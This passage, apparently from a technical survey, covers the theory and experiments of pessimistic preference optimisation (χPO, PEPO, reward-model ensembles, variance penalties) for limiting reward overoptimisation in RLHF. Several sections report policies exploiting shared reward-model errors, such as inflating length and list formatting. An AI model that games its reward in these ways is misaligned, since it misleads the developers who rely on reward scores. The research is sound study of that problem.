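This average is taken over the reference policy, which also produced the data, so the ordinary fitting error bounds it directly. Zhao and colleagues prove that the suboptimality, measured with the new penalty in place of the KL penalty, is then of order $\eta\log N/(\alpha n)$ without pessimism or any coverage condition. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

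The forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, swaps the order of the two policies, as VPO's supervised term does when the calibration policy is the reference policy. Until recently, the best known bound for offline learning with forward KL fell only as $1/\sqrt n$. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) use pessimism to prove the first $1/n$ rate, and they require the data to cover only the optimal policy. For finite sets of prompts and responses, their upper bound is of order $\eta C^2SA/n$ and their lower bound is of order $\eta SA/n$, so the right dependence on coverage is still unknown.

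The proof for the usual KL penalty does not carry over to forward KL, because lowering uncertain rewards does not guarantee that the relevant error falls steadily as the policy moves from the true optimum to the learned one. Zhao and colleagues instead write the gap exactly in terms of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, then use pessimism to bound the gap by $2\eta C^2$ times the mean squared error under the reference policy. As with ordinary KL, the fast rate disappears when the penalty is weak. They prove this with a lower bound for two responses, and leave open exactly where the rate changes in larger problems.

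A forward KL penalty gives little protection by itself in the three-response example. With β = 1 and the maximum-likelihood rewards, the policy answers C 59% of the time and earns a true reward of −0.34. The penalty stays small when the policy places probability on a rare response, as long as the common responses keep a reasonable share. With each reward lowered by two standard errors, the policy almost never answers C and earns a true reward of 0.67.

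### The three-response example under KL alone

The table compares greedy sampling, which uses the usual KL penalty with the reward estimate unchanged, with the method that lowers each estimated reward by two standard errors. Greedy sampling does better at β = 1, but not at lower values. The last three columns give true reward minus the KL penalty, the measure used in the theorems.

| β | Probability of C, greedy | True reward, greedy | Reward minus penalty, greedy | Reward minus penalty, pessimistic | Reward minus penalty, best possible |
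|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.565 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.04 | −0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.97 | −2.08 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The untrained reference policy scores 0.49 on both measures. Greedy sampling improves the true reward only at β = 1, and then only slightly. Other values of β don't help much, as the highest true reward it can reach is about 0.59, at a β of about 1.35. The KL penalty depends only on how far probabilities move, so a penalty strong enough to limit C also limits A, whose estimate is reliable. The pessimistic method lowers C specifically, so it can use a weak penalty and reaches a true reward of 0.96 at β = 0.25.

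The theorem for greedy sampling still holds here, but it gives no useful guarantee with so little data. True and estimated rewards span a range of 4, so at β = 0.25 the factor from the lemma is $e^{16}$, or about 9 million. C's probability starts at 0.01, so it can rise by a factor of at most 100. The fast rate does appear with more data. Suppose annotators make four times as many comparisons and C's estimate is again two standard errors too high. Its estimated reward is then 1 instead of 3. The greedy policy answers C only 2% of the time and has a true reward of 0.94, and its suboptimality falls from 2.91 to 0.03.

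### Whether the penalty should count

The main objection to these theorems is that they compare the learned policy with the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and that policy may obtain much less reward than one further from the reference. Users of a language model benefit from good responses, however much these differ from an earlier model's responses.

A guarantee for the penalised objective does imply one for reward alone, but the conversion is costly. For any comparison policy $\pi$,

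$$\mathbb E_\pi[r^*] - \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*] \;\le\; \text{suboptimality} + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

If the probabilities of $\pi$ are at most $C$ times those of the reference policy, the KL divergence is at most $\log C$. To bring the last term down to $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ must then be about $(\log C)/\varepsilon$, which turns the factor $e^\eta$ into $C^{1/\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 1,024 if $C$ is 2 and $10^{20}$ if $C$ is 100. The greedy theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for unpenalised reward unless the comparison policy is very close to the reference. KL-PCB avoids the exponential factor because its weak-penalty bound does not depend on $\eta$. When the comparison policy always gives the best response, KL-PCB needs on the order of $SAC/\varepsilon^2$ observations, which is the ordinary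 slow rate. A later method, χPO, obtains guarantees for unpenalised reward by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

Defenders of the penalised measure can reply that it is the objective practitioners optimise. Xiong and colleagues' reasons for the penalty, such as keeping a model varied and fluent, would apply even if the reward were known exactly. If β reflects how much developers value those qualities, the best policy for the penalised objective is the one they want.

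The reply is weaker when developers use the penalty because they distrust the reward model. They then choose β by checking how good the responses are, and distance from the reference policy is not bad in itself. Another method, PET, drops the KL penalty and relies on a pessimistic reward model. The reply also does not justify greedy sampling, which in the three-response example scores below the untrained reference policy even on the penalised objective, at all three values of β.

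## χPO: adding a chi-squared penalty to KL

In the three-response example, a KL penalty strong enough to control response C also keeps the policy from moving towards A. To avoid this, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL as a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. The paper's method, χPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Its guarantee concerns true reward without a KL term and requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. The guarantee also assumes that the reference policy generated the responses that annotators compared. A later method, PEPO, removes this assumption.

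### How the penalty grows

Write $z = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability ratio of a response. The chi-squared divergence is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big].$$

For large ratios, this grows with the square of $z$, while the KL term, $z\log z$, grows only slightly faster than $z$ itself. Suppose a policy raises one response to a probability of 10% and scales the others down in proportion:

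| Reference probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 | 5,000 |

A KL penalty thus distinguishes only weakly between a response that the reference policy gives once in ten thousand times and one it gives once in a million. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which combines the KL and chi-squared penalties in another variant of DPO, points out that the two divergences differ little when the policy cannot move far from the reference.

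### The algorithm

χPO is derived from the policy that maximises $\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The combined penalty averages $f(z) = \frac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z$, whose derivative is $z + \log z$. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\phi(z) + Z(x), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

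where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As in DPO, this constant cancels from reward differences, which leaves a loss for the policy alone:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z^+) - \beta\phi(z^-)\big]\Big).$$

The clip keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. Apart from the clip, the only change to DPO's code is to replace each $\log z$ with $z + \log z$.

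The KL term is needed because, under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails for those responses. The KL term contributes $\log z$, which falls without limit as $z$ approaches zero and so keeps every probability positive. Huang and colleagues show that any positive KL weight up to the chi-squared weight gives the same guarantee.

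Because $\phi(z)$ grows almost linearly for large $z$, a high reward raises a response's probability much less than under KL alone. The ratio is at most $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for the KL penalty. With $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the limits are 13 and about 163,000, respectively.

Developers who want a separate reward model can apply the chi-squared penalty with PPO instead. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for that version, which caps the ratio inside the penalty.

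### Why this is a form of pessimism

Let $e(y)$ be the error in the estimated reward of a response, measured relative to the average error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[|e|\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^2\big]}.$$

The last factor is the fitting error on responses like those in the data, and the comparisons keep this error small. The first factor limits how much the error can grow when the policy shifts to other responses. No function of the KL divergence can replace the first factor, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still put noticeable probability on a response whose reward is almost unmeasured.

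Under some conditions, the chi-squared penalty is also approximately proportional to the squared standard error of a policy's estimated gain over the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in each of $n$ pairs, annotators' choices were close to even, and every response has its own unknown reward. The squared standard error is then about $4D_{\chi^2}/n$. VPO calibrated on the reference policy would apply the same penalty in this case, with β equal to $2\alpha/n$.

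### The guarantee

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average ratio $C = \mathbb E_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$ of a comparison policy $\pi$, which equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$ and never exceeds the largest ratio. They assume that the policy class contains the optimum for the true reward under the mixed penalty, and that the reward differences implied by any policy in the class are at most $V$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constants,

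$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon\sqrt C + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon = V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J$ is true reward without any penalty, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class.

The first term comes from undervaluing the comparison policy, the second from penalising it, and the third from overoptimisation. The learned policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward under the mixed penalty. That reward can overestimate the policy's value by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}}$, while the penalty subtracts $\beta D_{\chi^2}$. The overestimate minus the penalty is at most $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, however far the policy moves.

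Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ gives a total of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $C$. A developer who does not know $C$ can set β to $\varepsilon$, but the number needed then grows as $C^2$. The numerical guarantee is still weak, because with $R = V = 3$, 100,000 comparisons, 95% confidence and a single policy in the class, $\varepsilon$ is about 6.6, more than the whole range of the reward.

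The result also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, where annotators' choices may be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with data that cover only the best policy. They propose a self-play version of χPO, which requires the data to cover a good reply to each policy.

### The three-response example

With β = 0.25 and the maximum-likelihood rewards, χPO answers A 85% of the time, B 7% and C 8%. Its true reward is 0.77, compared with −0.97 for the KL penalty alone.

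| β | Probability of C, KL alone | True reward, KL alone | Probability of C, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.97 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The choice of β matters less for χPO, which beats the untrained reference policy at every β above about 0.075. Its highest true reward is 0.77, compared with 0.59 for KL alone. Subtracting two standard errors from each reward still does better, reaching 0.96, because χPO leaves C's estimated reward at 3 and limits C only by its reference probability.

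### A case where KL fails at every β

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally common prompts in which the KL penalty does not work well for any value of β. For each prompt, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The rest of the time it gives a response with zero reward.

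On the first prompt, the safe response has reward 1/2, one rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The two functions in the reward class differ only in which rare response has reward 1. With a probability of about 37% for large $n$, neither rare response occurs in any recorded pair for this prompt. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one.

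Under the wrong reward function, the KL-regularised policy gives the worthless rare response odds of $e^{1/(2\beta)}/n$ against the safe one. To keep these odds below one, β must exceed $1/(2\log n)$, which shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. On the second prompt, the safe response is worth only $\log 2/(2\log n)$ and everything else is worth 0, so a policy with such a large β hardly moves towards the safe response. For any β, the loss relative to always giving the safe response is at least of order $1/\log n$.

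The next table gives the loss when maximum likelihood returns the wrong function:

| Comparisons | KL alone, best possible β | χPO, β = $1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00006 |

The KL policy's losses are small in absolute terms but decline very slowly. Halving a loss of order $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons.

VPO and RPO can fail on this problem too. The two candidate reward functions have the same best value, so their extra term does not break the tie. RPO's guarantee does not apply because a class of two isolated reward functions is not convex-like. χPO penalises the policy directly and does not need that condition.

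### How KL can both suffice and fail

A KL penalty is enough under the theorem for greedy sampling but fails in this construction. Wu and colleagues define success as reward minus the KL penalty and hold β fixed as data accumulate, whereas Huang and colleagues define it as reward alone, so β must shrink towards zero or the penalty will leave a permanent bias.

Converting one measure into the other shows that the results agree. In the construction, always giving the safe response has a KL divergence of $\log 2$ from the reference policy. For greedy sampling, the loss in reward alone is therefore at most of order

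$$\frac{e^{2/\beta}}{\beta n} + \beta\log 2.$$

The first term is small only if β is larger than about $2/\log n$, and the second is then at least of order $1/\log n$. Setting β to $4/\log n$ achieves that order, and the construction shows that no β can do better. The error falls this slowly because β has to shrink, and the factor $e^{2/\beta}$, which is constant when β is fixed, then grows rapidly.

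The chi-squared term removes this exponential factor. The mixed penalty has second derivative $1 + 1/z$, which is above 1, so the penalty belongs to the class for which Zhao and colleagues need neither pessimism nor a coverage condition. Their bound on the penalised loss is at most $1/(2\beta)$ times the mean squared error under the reference policy, which has the same form as the overoptimisation term in χPO's guarantee. Coverage appears only in the bias $\beta C$, when we convert the result to reward alone.

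χPO's loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, but this does not make it inferior to greedy sampling, because the two rates describe different measures of success. Even for the KL-penalised measure, the lower bound from Ji and colleagues rules out the fast rate once β falls to about $1/\sqrt n$, for a fixed number of prompts and fixed coverage. Which measure is relevant depends, as before, on whether the developer values closeness to the reference for its own sake.

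### Summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues used about 93,000 comparisons to train a Pythia model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged its summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
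| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting of one pass with β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the variation between runs. χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO overoptimises badly. But comparing the methods at the same β favours χPO, because its penalty includes DPO's and adds another. The two methods' best results in the table are nearly equal, so the evidence shows that χPO degrades less under poor settings but doesn't show that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

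The runs also differed from the algorithm in the theorem. The ratio $z$ made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues limited its size and replaced it with $z^a$. They tuned $a$ over 1/4 and 1 and the KL weight over two values, but did no comparable tuning for DPO. The settings they list are 1.25 and 2, which match these exponents if they are reporting $1 + a$. On that reading, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used $a = 1$, the exponent in the main theorem. They say smaller exponents also have single-policy guarantees, but with slower rates.

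This instability is likely to be worse for long texts. For the 100-token response discussed earlier, $z$ is about 13,800. With β = 0.05, the linear term alone is about 690, far beyond any plausible reward difference, and the clip removes the gradient. The fourth root of $z$ is only about 11, which may explain why the fourth-root version was easier to train.

### What the penalty leaves out

Like APPO's limit on probability ratios, the chi-squared penalty does not depend on how many comparisons a response has. If C's reward were 3 and the data measured it precisely, χPO with β = 0.25 would still answer C only 8% of the time and earn an average reward of about 1.09. Lowering β as the dataset grows weakens the penalty, but it does so equally for all rare responses, including those that annotators never compared.

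A more practical objection is that developers often train on responses from other models, in which case the reference probabilities are a poor guide to what the data cover. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with three responses. The data policy gave the best response 93% of the time, but the reference policy gave it only 0.025% of the time. χPO treated the best response's high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response, even though the data were sufficient to estimate that reward well. When the reference policy had also produced the data, χPO beat DPO.

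### PEPO: pessimism from disagreement between policies

Barla and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from the comparisons themselves:

1. Divide the comparisons into $L$ separate parts of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss, which adds a positive number $\lambda$ to the reward difference before applying the logistic function. The policy can then fit the same choices with a smaller difference in reward.
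3. When generating text, give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the policies assigns it, after putting their implied rewards on a common level.

The result is the KL-regularised optimum for the lowest reward that the ensemble implies. Responses on which the policies disagree lose probability, regardless of how likely they are under the reference policy.

In the three-response example, splitting the data into $L$ parts makes each standard error $\sqrt L$ times larger. With normal errors and four parts, the lowest of the four estimates is on average about two full-data standard errors below the mean. PEPO with β = 0.25 would then typically have a true reward of about 0.96, like the method that subtracts two standard errors. But the normal approximation is poor for C, because five or six comparisons leave only one or two in each part.

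The guarantee covers finite sets of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $C$ the average ratio of the comparison policy's probabilities to those of the data policy, and $C_\infty$ the largest such ratio. With $L = \lceil 3.5\log(SA^2/\delta)\rceil$ parts, suboptimality, including the KL penalty, is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{C\,e^{R}SA^2}{N}},\;\; \frac{C_\infty\,e^{R}SA^2}{\beta N}\right\}$$

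with probability at least $1-\delta$, ignoring logarithms and powers of $R$. PEPO needs to know neither the data policy nor $C$. The number of comparisons it needs grows in proportion to $C$, whereas χPO's grows as $C^2$ when β cannot be tuned to $C$. But the factor $A^2$ makes the bound useless for whole texts, and χPO's theorem allows general policy classes. Barla and colleagues leave open whether one method can have both advantages.

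The theory also requires many more policies than the experiments used. For 100 prompts, 20 responses and 95% confidence, it requires $L = 48$ policies, while the language-model runs used two to four. For each pair of responses, the proof bounds the chance that the lowest estimate is too high by $e^{-2L/7}$, so with three policies it guarantees only that this chance is at most 42%.

For the main experiments, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Each policy was a small set of extra weights added to one shared, frozen model. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when $L$ was large enough. Llama-3-70B judged answers to 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against those of the initial model. Win rates in percent were:

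| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

These results support PEPO in the setting it was designed for, but each comes from a single training run, and the table reports each method's best pass through the data. χPO used fixed settings, without the search over exponents that Huang and colleagues needed for stable training. The comparison may therefore reflect tuning as well as the mismatch between the data and the reference policy.

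Exact sampling from PEPO is slow. The sampler draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, and acceptance fell towards zero as training continued. Evaluation took about 80 hours on one graphics card. Barla and colleagues therefore used the lowest probability across the policies at each token and rescaled, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours. Their proof for this faster version assumes that rescaling at each token is equivalent to rescaling over whole responses. This is not true in general, so the guarantee is doubtful. Both versions need every policy at generation time, and neither produces a single model that developers can train further.

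## Reward-model ensembles and variance penalties in language models

PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, has to run several policies whenever it generates text. Developers can avoid this by training an ensemble of reward models instead, combining their scores into one number and training a single policy on it, usually with PPO. They can discard the reward models after training. If the combined score is low wherever the models disagree, this approach is an approximate form of pessimism that works with neural networks. It reduces overoptimisation in experiments, but does not protect against errors that all the models share.

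### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ that $K$ reward models give a response:

- the mean, $\bar r$
- the minimum, $\min_i r_i$
- the variance rule, $\bar r - \lambda s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses

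The mean is not pessimistic, because a single large overestimate raises it. The minimum is safe if at least one model does not overestimate the response. Coste and colleagues count the minimum's lack of hyperparameters as an advantage, but how pessimistic it is depends on the number of models. With independent normal errors, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.5 below. All three rules give each response a single score, so PPO can use the result like any other reward.

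Taking the minimum score across an ensemble makes sense only if the models' scores share a baseline, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose one model's scores for a prompt are all five points lower than the others'. It may predict the same preferences as the other models, yet the minimum will usually be its score for every response to the prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a small multiple of $(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls the baseline of each model's scores towards zero.

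### Large gains with simulated annotators

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large gold reward model replaces the annotators. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy 1.4 billion. The policy generated pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts and the gold model labelled them. Since human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also made a noisy dataset by reversing 25% of the labels. They trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, usually in ensembles of five. The models in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

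With best-of-n sampling and the 44-million-parameter models, there was no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500 when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. Taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the zero of the reward scale lies, so the shape of the curves is better evidence.

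Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. The three-response example has the same trade-off.

Coste and colleagues tracked how much the reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. Maximising the mean therefore moves the policy towards responses on which the models disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this. Ensembles still helped across dataset sizes and when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy. Four models did noticeably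 better than three, but a fifth added little.

### Shared errors with human annotators

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They could then compare "pretrain ensembles", whose members come from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members share one pretrained model.

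The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. However, they disagreed on the policy's best responses. For Reddit summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the models increased the disagreement further. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, but they also shared more overestimates.

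For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, best-of-n sampling beat the initial policy at these rates, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0 |

The rule for combining scores mattered less than the source of the ensemble's diversity. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. With PPO, pretrain ensembles overoptimised least often. The evaluating model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw more overoptimisation when they used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead.

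They also found changes in the policy's behaviour that even pretrain ensembles failed to prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out more numbers.

The members of an ensemble rewarded the same change in each case, so their scores showed no disagreement to penalise. The Reddit data contain a slight preference for longer summaries, which every model can learn and extend to lengths that annotators never saw. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data.

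The two studies differ in ways that could explain their conclusions. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, whereas human annotators may have consistent biases that every reward model learns. Coste and colleagues also tracked the gold score during each PPO run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained to near convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models.

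### How much disagreement reveals

A short calculation shows why similar models are a problem. If each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big), \qquad \text{expected } s^2 = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Suppose that five reward models have errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 2$ and a pairwise correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. The error of their mean score has a standard deviation of 1.83, only slightly less than that of a single model. But the standard deviation among the five scores is only about 0.89, so using it to estimate the error of the mean would understate that error by about half. Adding more models would help little, since the standard deviation of the mean's error cannot fall below 1.79.

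Training every model on the same data also gives them all the same sampling error. In the three-response example, C's estimate of 3 comes from five or six comparisons that happened to favour C. If each response has its own reward parameter, the loss has a single minimum, so every random seed leads to the same wrong estimate and the models agree perfectly. Neural networks trained from different seeds do disagree, since many networks fit the data about equally well, but their disagreement does not measure how much the estimates would change with a different sample of choices. Training each model on a random resample of the data, as Pace and colleagues did for Sim-OPRL, accounts for this sampling error.

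Research since 2023 supports the more cautious view. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that different seeds, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors once a policy has been optimised against them. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who trained language reward models on resampled data. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to their error, and choosing new comparisons based on disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to all the models starting from the same pretrained network.

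Some developers try to create diversity among ensemble members directly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a pretrained network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights for each member. The members were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates, so an extra training term pushes their added weights to point in different directions. Members with different weights can still share a preference for long answers, so this term encourages different errors without ensuring them.

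### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, minimum and variance rules from a single expression. It contains no language-model experiments.

They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$. With an ensemble, $p$ gives each of the $K$ scores equal probability. An adversary may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ but pays a KL cost for doing so:

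$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)\big\}.$$

This is the KL-regularised policy problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so it has the same kind of solution. The adversary reweights $p$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives the effective reward

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

In finance this quantity is called the entropic risk measure. The developer then trains the policy on $\tilde r$ with the usual KL penalty.

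When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move and $\tilde r$ is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving is free and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. Between these extremes, $\tilde r$ has the expansion

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p$ and $\kappa_3$ measures its skewness. If $p$ is normal, all the terms after the second are zero. The effective reward is then exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

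Suppose that ten reward models score response C in the three-response example. Eight give it 3 and two give it −1, its true reward. The mean is 2.2, and the other rules give:

| β | Exact effective reward | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.84 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.64 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −3.5 | −1 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 93%. This lowers the average reward to −0.73, and adding the KL term of 1.27 gives a total of 0.54. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives C a lower reward than any of the ten models does. It would rank C below a response that all ten models score at −2, even though they all score C above −2. The variance rule falls below the lowest score whenever β is less than about 0.44, because its penalty keeps growing as β shrinks, whereas the exact value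 can never fall below the lowest score.

The figures for the variance rule use the sample variance, which divides by $K-1$, as Hahami and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues divide by $K$, which would give 0.92 at β = 1 and −2.92 at β = 0.25. Correcting for skewness at β = 1 changes 0.78 to −0.25, which is further from the exact value, because the full expansion does not converge when β is below about 1.17.

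The exaggerated penalty does no harm here, because C is bad. If all ten models score A at 1 and B at 0, then at β = 0.25 the exact formula, the variance rule and the minimum all lead to a policy that almost never answers C and earns 0.98. The mean leads to a policy that answers C 70% of the time and earns −0.42. If all ten models wrongly score C at 3, every rule also gives 3, and the policy earns −0.97, as it would with a single reward model.

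### What the derivation leaves open

Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models and normal errors. The exact formula tends to overestimate the effective reward when the sample is small, since the sample may miss the low scores that affect the result most.

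Hahami and colleagues present $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that removes the need to tune λ, but a much smaller value has worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 when they measured disagreement during PPO. Their best KL penalty for the variance rule was 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. But if the models disagree less than they should, the right λ would be larger than the formula's value, and the one Coste and colleagues used was 500 times smaller. More likely, the adversary and the policy need different coefficients. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two play different roles but set them equal for simplicity.

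The derivation also does not show that uncertainty should lower the reward. A Bayesian version of the argument gives the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises uncertain rewards. For the ten models at β = 1, it gives C a reward of 2.78 instead of 0.54. Hahami and colleagues choose the pessimistic version to prevent reward hacking, so the case for pessimism still depends on the guarantees and experiments discussed elsewhere.

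With the original estimates and standard errors from the three-response example, and β = 0.25, the normal formula lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.98 and C's from 3 to −5. These reductions are 0.2 and 4 standard errors respectively, whereas a confidence bound subtracts the same number of standard errors from each. The resulting policy earns 0.98, slightly more than the 0.96 it earns when two standard errors are subtracted, because the normal formula barely penalises A.

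### The cost of an ensemble

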